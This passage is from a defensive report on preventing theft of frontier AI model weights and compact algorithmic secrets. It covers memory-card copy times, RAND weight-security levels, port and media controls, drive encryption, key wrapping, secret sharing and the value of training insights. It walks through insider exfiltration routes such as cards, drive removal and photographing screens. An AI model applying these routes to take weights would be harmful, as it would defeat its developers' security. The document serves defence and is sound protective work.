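CFexpress cards avoid this trade-off. Sandisk's 4 TB card can hold two copies of K3, and at its sustained speed of 3,100 MB/s, copying the model would take a little over eight minutes. The card's guaranteed and advertised speeds are nearly the same because it is designed to record high-resolution video without interruption. It costs about $4,400, fifteen times as much as the cheapest 2 TB microSD card in the table, and needs a suitable reader.

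### Whether models will outgrow the cards

If models grow faster than storage, their size might protect them again. Growth in card capacity has slowed. Meyer (2017), in *SanDisk's New Memory Card Lets Phones Store a Record 400GB of Data*, recalled that manufacturers had been proud of 8 GB microSD cards a decade earlier. Capacity therefore grew fiftyfold in those ten years, to 400 GB, but only fivefold in the nine years since, to 2 TB.

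The capacity of microSD cards grew unevenly. *1TB microSD Cards Are Coming to a Store Near You* (Price, 2019) reported the first 1 TB cards, which Sandisk priced at $449.99. Cards of 1.5 TB were on sale by spring 2024, and 2 TB cards followed at the end of that year. Open models grew much faster over the same period.

| Date | Largest microSD card | A leading open model | Size as released | Copies per card |
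|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1 TB | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 6 GB | about 160 |
| Mid-2022 | 1 TB | BLOOM, 176 billion | 350 GB | 2.8 |
| Mid-2024 | 1.5 TB | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 810 GB | 1.9 |
| Mid-2025 | 2 TB | Kimi K2, 1 trillion | 1 TB | about 2 |
| Mid-2026 | 2 TB | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 1.3 |

The margin fell from 160 copies to just over one, though most of that drop came before mid-2022. Since then, developers have reduced the number of bits per parameter almost as fast as they have added parameters. K3 has 6.9 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1, but its file is only about twice as large, because Meta released Llama 3.1 at 16 bits per parameter and Moonshot AI released K3 at about 4.5.

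Developers can't repeat that saving indefinitely. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a file by 75%, but going from 4 to 2.5 shrinks it by less than half. Further growth in parameters should therefore increase file sizes more directly. If parameter counts rose by another factor of 6.9 over the next two years and storage stayed at 4.5 bits, the leading open model would take up about 10.8 TB. That growth rate is deliberately steep, since model sizes have sometimes stalled or shrunk.

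A model of 10.8 TB would no longer fit on one microSD card, but a person could carry it just as easily. It would take six of today's cards, which together occupy one cubic centimeter, or three 4 TB cards if those finally reach the market. Bulk alone would be a real obstacle only if models outgrew the largest server drives, and a 245 TB drive can hold a model of more than 400 trillion parameters at 4.5 bits each.

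Growth in model size would have more effect on copying time. The same 10.8 TB would take about 29 hours to copy at the UHS-I limit, compared with 4.2 hours for K3. A fast SSD or a set of CFexpress cards would still need only about an hour, so the larger size adds protection only against slow media.

Storage card prices have risen, but an extra $200 won't deter a thief who wants a model that cost many millions of dollars to train. Wccftech's *The SanDisk Extreme PRO 4TB SD Card Will Arrive In 2025* found a 1.5 TB microSD card at $109.99 in the spring of 2024. In October 2026, Horne reported that a Sandisk card of the same capacity was on sale for $299.99, its lowest price of the year. TechSpot attributes the increase to the boom in AI data centers, which buy huge amounts of flash memory.

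New card sizes arrive slowly. According to DIY Photography's *SanDisk Unveils Huge Capacity 4TB microSD and 8TB SD Cards*, Sandisk first showed a 1 TB SD card in 2016 and took three years to bring it to market. The 4 TB cards have missed a planned launch in 2025. Checking the largest cards on sale once a year is probably enough to keep a site's assumptions current.

### Which limit still binds

K3 fits on a 2 TB microSD or SD card, so the remaining limit is speed. Copying it takes hours, which mainly helps a site that watches for large transfers.

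Capacity is the main limit on the faster SD and microSD Express cards, but storing the weights at lower precision can get around it. At its released size of 1.56 TB, K3 does not fit on a 1 TB card, but at 2.5 bits per parameter it takes up only about 875 GB. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits as released, at 865 GB. Copying either V4 Pro or the smaller version of K3 to Nextorage's 1 TB card would take under an hour at the advertised speed, or about 2.7 hours at the guaranteed 90 MB/s.

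Most phones also lack the capacity to hold the weights, since they commonly have 128 to 512 GB of storage. The exceptions are the most expensive phones and those with a card slot. A reviewer should count a phone with a card slot as a phone plus a 2 TB card.

Neither storage capacity nor copying speed would prevent someone from copying K3's weights to a CFexpress card, an 8 TB M.2 drive or a server SSD. A pocket SSD also has ample room, but a slow one may need hours to copy them. A model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4.5 bits each, would still fit on a single 8 TB drive.

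Neither limit protects smaller models on any medium in the table. Even a card writing at 10 MB/s could store a 13.5 GB model in 23 minutes.

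## What else a thief of weights would need, and how each need is denied

Suppose an employee owns a 2 TB microSD card, which is large enough for Kimi K3. To leave with the model, the employee also needs a readable copy of the weights, a machine that will write to the card, enough undisturbed time to fill it, and a way out of the building. The theft fails if any one of these is missing.

A thief must meet every condition, and the chance of doing so can't be higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one. A single reliable control is therefore enough to prevent the theft, but sites use several because nobody can be certain that a control works. Three controls that each fail one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, will all fail together one time in a thousand. If one administrator can switch off all three, they could fail together as often as one time in ten.

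RAND therefore counts independent security layers, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. It recommends two at WSL3, four at WSL4 and eight at WSL5. Testers check each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system.

Capacity is the one condition a site can't control, because card makers decide what to sell. The site does decide who can read the weights, which ports its servers have, who watches the logs and who comes through the door.

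A control also has to cover every copy of the weights. RAND points out that a thief can take a poorly protected copy from a company whose security is otherwise comprehensive. At WSL2, researchers may make their own copies on other servers, as long as the company either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches for them. At WSL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and employees can't add more.

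### A readable copy

Encryption at rest keeps stored data scrambled, so a drive is useless without its key. RAND recommends keys of at least 128 bits at WSL1 and 256 bits from WSL2 upward. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need around 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. A thief therefore has to get the key or find somewhere the weights are already unscrambled.

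Encryption at rest works well against someone who takes the storage itself. It does little against an employee whose account may open the file, because the system decrypts the file for that account. For this reason RAND's WSL3 takes away direct read access even from authorized users and offers three substitutes:

- Staff use the model only through services that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns text. The reviewers have to consider what thousands of requests would reveal, as well as what one would.
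- Researchers run whatever code they like on a secure server, but the server limits how much data comes out. RAND's example is a total of less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year.
- Engineers work freely with the weights in a room whose computers have no outside connections, and security staff keep electronic devices from entering or leaving.

For K3, an output limit of 1 percent of the file a year is 15.6 GB. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need 130 years to export K3, but 50 accounts could export 600 GB a year, or 38 percent of the file. The two examples are therefore inconsistent for a model of this size, and a reviewer should check the total across all accounts.

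RAND also advises assuming that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a thief might manage with lower precision or only some of the parameters. On that assumption, one researcher would need 13 years to steal the useful part, and all 50 together would need about three months. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work. The limits protect small models less, because a single quota would cover a 13.5 GB model in 14 months.

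The weights also need protection while the model is running, because the chips have to work with them unencrypted. Confidential computing keeps the unencrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read. In RAND's WSL4 design, this environment generates the encryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that the company has audited and signed, and that code outputs only the model's answers.

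RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this would help, but in mid-2024 the version for AI chips was not ready for production use and did not protect against physical attacks. A reviewer should ask whether the hardware now installed at a site protects against them.

### A machine that will write to the card

RAND's rule that weights stay on servers, which begins at WSL2, also limits where a thief could use a card. Laptops have USB ports, often have card slots, and go home with their owners. If no laptop ever holds the weights, the site can concentrate on the machines in the compute hall and those that can reach them over the network.

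A company can block a port with software or physically. At WSL3, software blocks USB devices that the company hasn't approved, so the rule doesn't depend on employees remembering it. But an administrator can change a software setting, and a faulty update can undo it. At WSL4, the company removes the USB ports or fills them with epoxy, and removes parts the server doesn't need, such as Wi-Fi modules. At WSL5, it disables nearly all unneeded means of communication at the hardware level.

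Technicians may need a port to repair a server, so a site that has closed all its ports needs another procedure for these repairs. For instance, it could remove the server's drives and then move the server to a supervised bench.

Removable media are easier to police if ordinary work never requires them. Microsoft says it does not use USB flash drives, external hard drives or discs to operate services in its data centers. Under a rule like that, a guard who finds a flash drive near the servers doesn't have to judge whether its owner has a good reason to have it.

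### Enough undisturbed time

Copying K3 to a microSD card takes three to fourteen hours. A site can use that time if it records who reads the weights and somebody acts on the records.

The amount of data read is a poor alarm by itself, because a server normally reads the entire file when it starts the model. A better alarm compares each read with what is normal for that account and machine. It should go off when an account that usually reads a few megabytes reads a terabyte, or when the data goes to a machine that doesn't run models. It should also add up reads over days and weeks. At WSL4, RAND recommends a stricter approach that raises an alert whenever a communication with the protected servers doesn't match one of a small set of known patterns.

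The records are of little use if the person they incriminate can edit them. RAND's WSL2 calls for logs that accept new entries but no changes. At WSL4, hardware enforces this, for example through a one-way link to a separate network. WSL2 also includes a qualified response team on call around the clock.

Two-person access makes it harder for anyone to reach or copy the weights alone. At WSL3, several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each full copy, and no more than 20 people can make one. At higher levels, RAND also restricts access to the server room. At WSL4, even two people together can't reach the servers without further approval, which guards against collusion. At WSL5, nobody interacts with the system without other trusted staff present.

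Cameras can also record someone connecting a device or pulling out a drive. Microsoft has them on the front and back of every server rack.

None of this gives a site much protection from a CFexpress card, which could copy K3 in about eight minutes. To stop such a device, the site has to block the copy by closing its ports or giving nobody read access.

### A way out of the building

At Microsoft's data centers, people go through full-body metal detection when they leave the server floor, then pass a final checkpoint as they exit the facility. This should work reasonably well for detecting server drives, laptops and other objects of that size. According to an older US Office of Justice Programs document on prison security, a metal detector doesn't show what kind of object it has detected. Guards therefore need to know what each person may carry and have the authority to check.

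A microSD card is much harder to find. Police Magazine reports that police searches often missed hidden storage devices because they were so small, and Thompson's *Dogs Are Sniffing Out Electronics* cites a Seattle detective whose trained dog finds devices that investigators had missed about 30 percent of the time. Officers searching a building usually have far more time than a guard has for each person at an exit, so a site should assume that some cards will get through.

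Exit screening can still deter people and catch larger objects. But if a site's weights are safe only when guards find every card, the site doesn't have a reliable control and should look for one nearer the servers.

### What RAND recommends at each level

The table summarizes the physical and media measures that each level adds in RAND's 2024 benchmarks.

| Level | Access to the servers | Devices and removable media |
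|---|---|---|
| WSL1 | Guarded data centers, mostly those of ordinary cloud providers | No specific rule; the company trusts staff to keep sensitive data on its own devices and systems |
| WSL2 | Only authorized people enter; the site restricts and logs visitors | Weights only on servers; staff learn never to plug untrusted devices into work machines |
| WSL3 | At least two locked or staffed entrances between public space and the servers; frequent sweeps for intruders, such as hourly | Software blocks unapproved USB devices; routine searches for unauthorized devices, such as monthly |
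| WSL4 | Guards and digital systems on every route; a paper and a digital record of every entry | No phones, laptops or USB sticks in or near the protected area; no usable USB ports |
| WSL5 | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone | Several people review anything that leaves with data on it; frequent inspections of equipment, such as weekly |

The general ban on devices near the weights in RAND's benchmark starts only at WSL4, so a company at WSL3 can allow phones in its compute hall and still follow the benchmark, unless it has chosen the isolated room with free access to the weights. RAND expects keeping electronics out of such a room to become harder over time.

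The monthly search at WSL3 can find a device left in place, but it is too infrequent to interrupt a copy that takes hours. The site needs its alarms and port controls to stop such a copy.

WSL5 has the most detailed rules on media. Data that has to leave the isolated network must be encrypted and carried on media that are easy to destroy and have a capacity of at most a hundredth of the size of the weights. RAND suggests optical discs. For K3 the limit is 15.6 GB, so a 4.7 GB DVD would be acceptable but a 25 GB Blu-ray would not.

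No more than 50 GB may leave per month through all channels combined. Removing K3 would take 31 months at that rate, but a 13.5 GB model would fit within a single month's allowance. A site that keeps small but valuable models on the same network should set a lower limit for them or rely on the people who review each transfer.

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve WSL5. Its experts broadly agreed about the measures at the two lowest levels but disagreed more as the levels rose. Some thought WSL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable.

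### Removing a drive that already holds the weights

A thief who removes an installed drive from a server avoids several of these obstacles. They don't have to spend time copying, find an open port or make an unusual read that could set off an alarm. One large server SSD could hold more than 150 copies of K3, and a technician removing it may appear to be doing routine work.

Storage systems often spread a file over many drives, so one drive may hold only part of a model. A site shouldn't rely on this, because servers may keep a complete copy on a local drive so they can start quickly, and RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

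The main protection is to encrypt the drive and keep whatever unlocks it somewhere else. Many server drives are self-encrypting, meaning they encrypt everything written to them and nobody can turn this off. But such a drive usually stores its own encryption key, so if it unlocks for any computer that supplies power, a thief can still read it. An auditor should confirm that the drive locks whenever it loses power and that the credential for unlocking it is kept elsewhere.

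An inventory lets a site discover that a drive is missing. Microsoft says it tracks hard disks from when they enter service until they are erased. An auditor can test such a system by checking that the number of drives bought equals the number installed, in storage, or recorded as erased, destroyed or returned with authorization. If a site has bought 10,000 drives and can account for 9,998, the missing two could hold more than 300 copies of K3.

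The stock count has to use serial numbers, because the total would still look right if someone had swapped one drive for another. The servers can also report when a drive stops responding. If staff compare these reports with repair orders every day, they will learn of an unplanned removal long before the next count.

Drives also leave a site legitimately, when they fail or the company replaces them. The US standards agency, NIST, covers this in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88r2), whose final version replaced the 2014 one in September 2025. It focuses on how an organization should run its whole program for clearing and disposing of storage. It now refers readers to other standards for most technical methods, but has expanded its advice on cryptographic erase.

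Cryptographic erase destroys the key and leaves the encrypted data in place. In the July 2025 draft of the guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) note that this usually takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting a 245 TB drive at 3,000 MB/s would take almost 23 hours. Overwriting is also unreliable on flash storage, because old data may survive in spare space that ordinary write commands can't reach.

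The draft rules out this method if anyone stored sensitive data on the drive before turning encryption on, or if nobody knows whether they did. It also requires the organization to destroy every copy of the key, including backups. Keeping keys away from drives is the right choice against theft, but it adds work when a site retires a drive, because the site has to show that the key is gone from every system that ever held it.

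A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, and physical destruction may then be the only option. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or pulverizing electronic storage except for the least sensitive data, because modern media pack so much information into so little material. A microSD card is the size of a fingernail, so a shredder that left pieces that big could leave terabytes intact. Their draft's other methods include melting and incineration.

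Manufacturers may want a failed drive back before they replace it under warranty. The draft treats a drive exchanged this way as outside the organization's control, but a drive under repair remains under control if the work is supervised on site or the repair company's contract protects the confidentiality of the data. A company can keep control of drives that have held valuable weights by giving up the warranty credit and destroying them itself. The credit for even an expensive drive is tiny compared with the cost of training a large model.

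Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend a certificate for each item, listing its serial number, how the organization erased or destroyed it, how someone verified the result, where the item went and who signed for it. An auditor can match these certificates against the inventory. Any failed drive that has left the server but has no certificate should still be on the premises, and the auditor can ask to see it.

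### Keys as compact secrets

Once a huge file is encrypted, protecting it means protecting a very small key. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, while K3's weights take up about 49 billion times as much. Written in hexadecimal, which uses the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, the key is 64 characters long. Anyone who sees it on a screen could photograph it or copy it onto a scrap of paper.

A key is useless without the encrypted data, but companies often guard encrypted copies less carefully because the encryption is supposed to make them safe. If a key leaks, anyone who has it can read any copy they obtain that was encrypted with it, including backups and discarded drives that the company thought were safe. Changing the key afterward protects only copies that nobody has taken yet.

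Sites can avoid much of this risk by ensuring that no person ever sees a key. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates keys and uses them without releasing them. In a common arrangement, one key encrypts the weights, and a second, called a wrapping key, encrypts the first. The wrapping key stays inside the module. When a server needs to load the model, it sends the encrypted first key to the module, which checks that the server has permission and then decrypts that key.

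Someone who steals a drive and the encrypted key stored on it still can't read the weights, because the wrapping key is at the site. The weak point is then permission to use the module, since anyone who can tell it to unlock the weights doesn't need to know the wrapping key. The site should therefore restrict and log these requests as strictly as access to the weights. The key stored on the drive also has to be unencrypted while the server uses it, preferably inside a trusted execution environment.

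For WSL5, RAND proposes that devices like these hold the weights as well as the keys, and run and fine-tune the model without being able to output its weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024.

Some keys need a backup outside the module, because a company that loses its only key loses its data. Splitting the backup prevents any one person from using it. Cutting the 64 characters in half would work badly, since each holder would know half the key. Secret sharing is a better method, in which a single share reveals nothing. For a key that any two people can recover together, the share for person number x is:

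share = (key + a × x) mod p

Here p is a prime number larger than any possible key, a is a random number below p that the system discards afterward, and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p.

A toy example uses p = 11, a key of 7 and a = 5. Person 1 gets 12 mod 11, which is 1. Person 2 gets 17 mod 11, which is 6, and person 3 gets 22 mod 11, which is 0. Persons 1 and 2 can subtract their shares to find that a is 5, then work back to the key, 7. Person 1 alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key from 0 to 10, exactly one value of a would give the same share.

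With three shares in separate safes, the company can lose one and still recover the key, and a thief who photographs one gains nothing. Any two holders can recover the key together, so the holders should work in different teams. A company worried about larger conspiracies can use a version that requires three or more shares. The holders should also combine their shares inside a security module, because reassembling the key on an ordinary laptop could put all 64 characters on a screen, where a thief could photograph them.

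At WSL5, RAND recommends having no recovery system for the keys that protect the weights, so that there is none to steal or misuse. If a company following this advice loses a key, it permanently loses whatever that key protects, which could be a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Below WSL5, a split backup is probably the better compromise.

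## How small the other secrets are

Some of the secrets at an AI site are even shorter than a 64-character key. One of the most useful findings about training language models, "20 tokens per parameter", fits in 23 characters. Kimi K3's weights take up about 68 billion times as much space.

That finding is public, like the other examples measured here. The secrets that companies still keep are probably similar in size, since researchers write them in the same notation and programming languages.

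### From a ratio to a code base

The 20-to-1 ratio tells a developer how to divide a training budget. Training a language model takes roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The same budget can therefore pay for a large model that sees little text or a small model that sees a lot. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models and found that the two quantities should grow together, so that a developer who doubles the parameters also doubles the text. They then trained a model called Chinchilla with a quarter of the parameters of their earlier Gopher and four times the data. It used the same computing power and did better on a wide range of tests.

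Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Gopher and GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Their developers had made them too large for the amount of training data, and a rival who overheard Chinchilla's ratio before publication could have avoided the same mistake.

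A formula takes up little more space. The central one in the transformer, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), is about 40 characters long:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For each fragment of text, the model compares a query (Q) with the keys (K) of other fragments. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses them to average the values (V). Dividing by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that the model learns very slowly. Most of this line was not new in 2017. The Google researchers wrote that existing dot-product attention was identical except for the division, so their change to the formula is about five characters long. (The transformer as a whole contains more, including the decision to drop the word-by-word processing that earlier models relied on.)

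*DAPO* (2025), a paper by researchers at ByteDance and two universities, describes a method for training models to reason. It lists the training settings in one paragraph of about 900 characters, which gives the learning rate, the number of questions per batch (512), the number of answers per question (16) and several limits. It also includes pseudocode, an outline of a program in something close to English. The pseudocode has 11 numbered lines and comes to perhaps 1,500 characters with the formulas it refers to.

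The size of a slide deck is harder to estimate because pictures take up most of the file. Twenty conference slides with sixty words each contain about 7 kilobytes (KB) of text, but charts can easily bring the file to 5 megabytes (MB). A training pipeline of 30,000 lines, at 50 characters a line, takes only 1.5 MB. DAPO runs on verl, a public code base of this kind.

| Secret | Example | Approximate size | Copies in the space of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) |
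|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 20 tokens per parameter | 23 bytes | 68 billion |
| Formula | Attention | 40 bytes | 39 billion |
| Training configuration | DAPO's settings | 900 bytes | 1.7 billion |
| Pseudocode | DAPO's algorithm and formulas | 1.5 KB | 1 billion |
| Slide deck, text only | 20 slides | 7 KB | 220 million |
| Code base | 30,000 lines | 1.5 MB | 1 million |
| Slide deck with charts | 20 slides | 5 MB | 310,000 |

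The limits on carrying K3 don't apply to anything in this table. Even a card that writes at 10 MB/s could store the code base in about a sixth of a second.

The whole file may also be much larger than the part worth stealing. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the 77 records set by March 2026. One involved lowering a single setting from 30 to 15, so anyone who already has the rest of the code, as every contestant does, needs only that number to reproduce the change.

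### What a photograph or a memory can hold

A typical phone photo is 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, or about 12 megapixels. If a legible character needs a space 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels high, the photo has room for about 60,000 characters. Blur, glare and margins might halve that to 30,000, which is still about ten pages of dense print.

A photograph of a screen usually captures much less, because the screen shows less. If an editor displays 50 lines of 50 characters, the picture contains 2,500 characters, and a better camera can't capture more. One picture is enough for DAPO's configuration or its pseudocode, while the 30,000-line code base would take 600. K3 would take 52 million, even if each picture held 30,000 characters and each character encoded a whole byte.

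People remember meaning much better than wording. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs played recorded passages to listeners and then asked whether a test sentence matched one they had heard. After about 27 seconds of further speech, they could barely detect changes in wording that kept the meaning, but they still noticed most changes in meaning.

People can recall very little unfamiliar material exactly. Nelson Cowan reviewed earlier experiments in 2001 and concluded that people can hold about four items in mind at once, where an item is anything the person already recognizes as a unit. In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and colleagues described a student who needed more than 230 hours of training to go from repeating 7 random digits to repeating 79. Those 79 digits contain about 33 bytes of information, roughly as much as one encryption key.

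Meaningful text is easier to memorize. An actor who plays Hamlet learns more than 11,000 words, or about 60 KB, usually over weeks of work with the script. There is no obvious limit to what a determined person could memorize given enough time with a document, but the amount would still be tiny compared with a model. K3 is 26 million times the size of Hamlet's part.

For most insights, though, the thief doesn't need the exact text. Katherine McKeithen and colleagues found in 1981 that expert programmers recalled far more of a real program than beginners did, but lost this advantage when the lines were in random order. The experts were remembering what the program did. A researcher in the field may remember an 11-line algorithm as three or four ideas and can write new code for them later. A technician who glimpsed the same algorithm would probably remember very little of it.

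People are most likely to forget the numbers. A researcher might remember that DAPO uses different upper and lower limits on how far one step can change the model, but not that they are 0.28 and 0.2. A competent team can often find good values again by experiment, although this takes computing power.

### Six properties of an insight

Size is one of four properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use to describe how hard an insight is to protect. They add two more that affect how much an attacker would want it. The table applies all six to the 20-to-1 ratio, as if one company had discovered it and kept it private.

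| Property | What a reviewer asks | The 20-to-1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much would someone have to copy or remember? | One number |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Everyone who plans a large training run |
| Medium and location | Where does it exist? | Planning documents, settings files, slides, people's memories |
| Observability | Can outsiders work it out from the product? | Not easily for a closed model; by simple division if the developer publishes both counts |
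| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | On most language models |
| Shelf life | How soon will it be obsolete, or found by someone else? | Probably a few years at most, since other large laboratories could run similar experiments |

Unlike the others, observability is not affected by any control inside the building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders noticed easily and copied. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

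The researchers' finding that valuable insights are no easier to defend than minor ones is less surprising given what makes an insight defensible or valuable. An insight is easy to defend if it is large and few people need it, and valuable if it works in many places and stays ahead of rivals for a long time. These properties need not occur together and may often conflict. A large pipeline written for one company's data center is hard to carry but of limited use elsewhere, while an idea that works on everybody's hardware has to be general, and general ideas tend to be short. In their summary, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go slightly further and list compactness and broad usefulness among the traits that make insights both valuable and hard to secure.

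Their evidence is the judgment of their expert panel and a few famous examples. Some numerical support comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which tried to identify the inventions that had made training more efficient. The researchers removed or replaced individual techniques in small models, measured how much more computing power the models then needed, and extrapolated to larger ones. They estimated that the techniques they studied had together made training 3,360 times as efficient by 2023. Replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer accounted for a factor of 352, and adopting Chinchilla's balance of data and parameters accounted for a factor of 3.7. Because gains multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms, and these two ideas made up 88 percent of the total on that scale.

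Both ideas are near the top of the size table. However, Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They also could study only published inventions.

### What a few lines are worth

In the CFR interview of March 2025, Amodei said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was listing what Anthropic wanted from the US government, and the remark supported a request for help against industrial espionage. Anthropic would benefit from that help and from people believing that its methods are worth stealing. Amodei didn't name a secret or explain the figure, but the head of an AI company is in a good position to know how much its methods save.

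A rough calculation can test whether the number is plausible:

value to a thief ≈ share of computing cost saved × yearly training budget × years of head start

The head start is the time until the thief would have found the idea anyway. Suppose that a method halves the cost of training, that the thief spends $1 billion a year on training, and that the thief gains three months. The secret is then worth $125 million. For a thief who spends $1 million a year, the same secret is worth $125,000. (The formula leaves out whatever the thief earns from having a better model, so it may be far too low for a company that sells one.)

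Halving the cost is a realistic assumption. Muon, the training method that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun and is short enough to write on a page. *Muon* (2025) reports tests in which the method matched the results of AdamW, a standard method, with 48 to 52 percent of the computing power. So Amodei's figure is believable for a secret held by a company with a very large budget, though it would be wrong for nearly everyone else.

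A small budget puts the thief at a second disadvantage, because some ideas save a smaller share of computing power at a small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that their transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as their LSTM at reaching a modest standard, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a stricter one that took more computing power. At small scales, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total gain from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

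Stolen weights are much easier to use, because the thief only has to rent a server, but the model will become outdated as better ones appear. An insight can stay useful for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training on human ratings. Someone who had stolen that technique before it was published could have made every later language model they trained much more useful. They therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. They also point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them.

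In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues for putting the main effort into protecting weights. Brundage suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, because people can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Such secrets also matter only to someone with the hardware to use them. Weights are enormous, and hardly anyone needs direct access to them. Brundage imagines writing out a model's parameters by hand at one per second, which for K3 would take about 89,000 years.

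This is a good argument about where the industry can expect results, but the point about hardware is weaker, because the thieves with the most reason to want an insight are rival developers and states, which often have plenty of hardware. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of one model, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A company like that could use a stolen method at once. If a reviewer expects a criminal group, the weights are almost always more valuable to steal than the insights, but the reverse may be true if the expected thief is a well-equipped rival.

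### Whether the few lines are enough

Researchers know many things they have never written down, such as which settings tend to fail and what a healthy training run looks like. If an idea works only with this tacit knowledge, a thief who has just the few lines may not be able to use it.

The DAPO researchers ran something close to a test of this. DeepSeek had published the formula for its own reasoning method, called GRPO, which has a model answer the same question several times and then scores each answer against the group:

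advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The DAPO researchers applied the published method to the same 32-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had used. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from near zero to 30 percent, while DeepSeek had reached 47 percent. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details, and noted that other groups had also struggled to reproduce its results.

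They then added changes one at a time. Ignoring answers that ran past the length limit raised the score to 36. Raising one limit from 0.2 to 0.28 brought it to 38, a gradual penalty for overlong answers to 41, and a different way of averaging to 42. Finally, they discarded questions where the model's answers were all right or all wrong and drew new ones until the batch was full, which raised the score to 50. On the discarded questions, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

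The published formula therefore helped a good deal, but not enough to match DeepSeek. The five changes the team had to work out for itself were also compact, and all of them fit in one photograph. Once somebody writes such knowledge down in a slide deck or a settings file, it becomes another small secret and no longer protects the company.

Careful tuning can matter more than the idea itself. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) examined a reported improvement to Muon that seemed to cut the required computing power by a factor of 1.52 when the old and new versions used the same settings. After Xin tuned each version separately, the factor fell to 1.03. In the calculation above, for a company that spends $1 billion a year and gains three months, this lowers the secret's value from about $86 million to $7 million. Xin's models were very small, and the remaining advantage grew with model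 size, so the value to a large developer could be higher.

Xin also found that the best settings shift as models grow. A thief who copies one company's settings and trains a model of another size may have to search for new ones. Methods sometimes need changes at larger scales too. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that researchers added two features to Muon for large language models, one that keeps parameters from growing too large and one that adjusts the size of each update. Both are short, but someone had to discover that they helped.

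AI systems now do some of this work. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could reproduce known speedrun records. The agents received the code for the previous record and, in some trials, pseudocode or a short paper describing the improvement. Even with detailed hints, they struggled to match the human results. The agents used models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now badly out of date.

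Newer models can find many of the improvements without hints. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. The agents had no internet access. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap. Almost all the models found the same successful ideas. The better ones differed by testing more carefully, repeating borderline experiments and retrying ideas that had failed under earlier conditions.

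The contest doesn't show that rivals would rediscover a company's secrets in nine days. It involves a model of 124 million parameters, whereas a single experiment on a leading model can cost millions of dollars. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, and they may have learned the winning ideas from published papers during their own training. They also knew from the start that a better method existed, which is itself useful information.

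People have often rediscovered these secrets quickly too. The DAPO team surpassed DeepSeek's score within two months of DeepSeek's paper. Brundage notes that DeepSeek's approach was similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier, and judged at the time that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main area of competition. But these rivals had already seen that reasoning models worked. An idea that leaves no trace in a product could stay secret for longer, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others might for years.

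Knowledge of failed experiments may keep its value longest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recorded knowledge of what does not work as one aspect of an insight, and such knowledge rarely becomes public. METR points out that the speedrun's history lists the ideas that succeeded but not the ones that failed. Products don't reveal the failures either. A one-page list of twenty expensive failures could save a rival months of work, but a company that classifies only its successes might leave it on an open shared drive.

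## By which routes secrets have left

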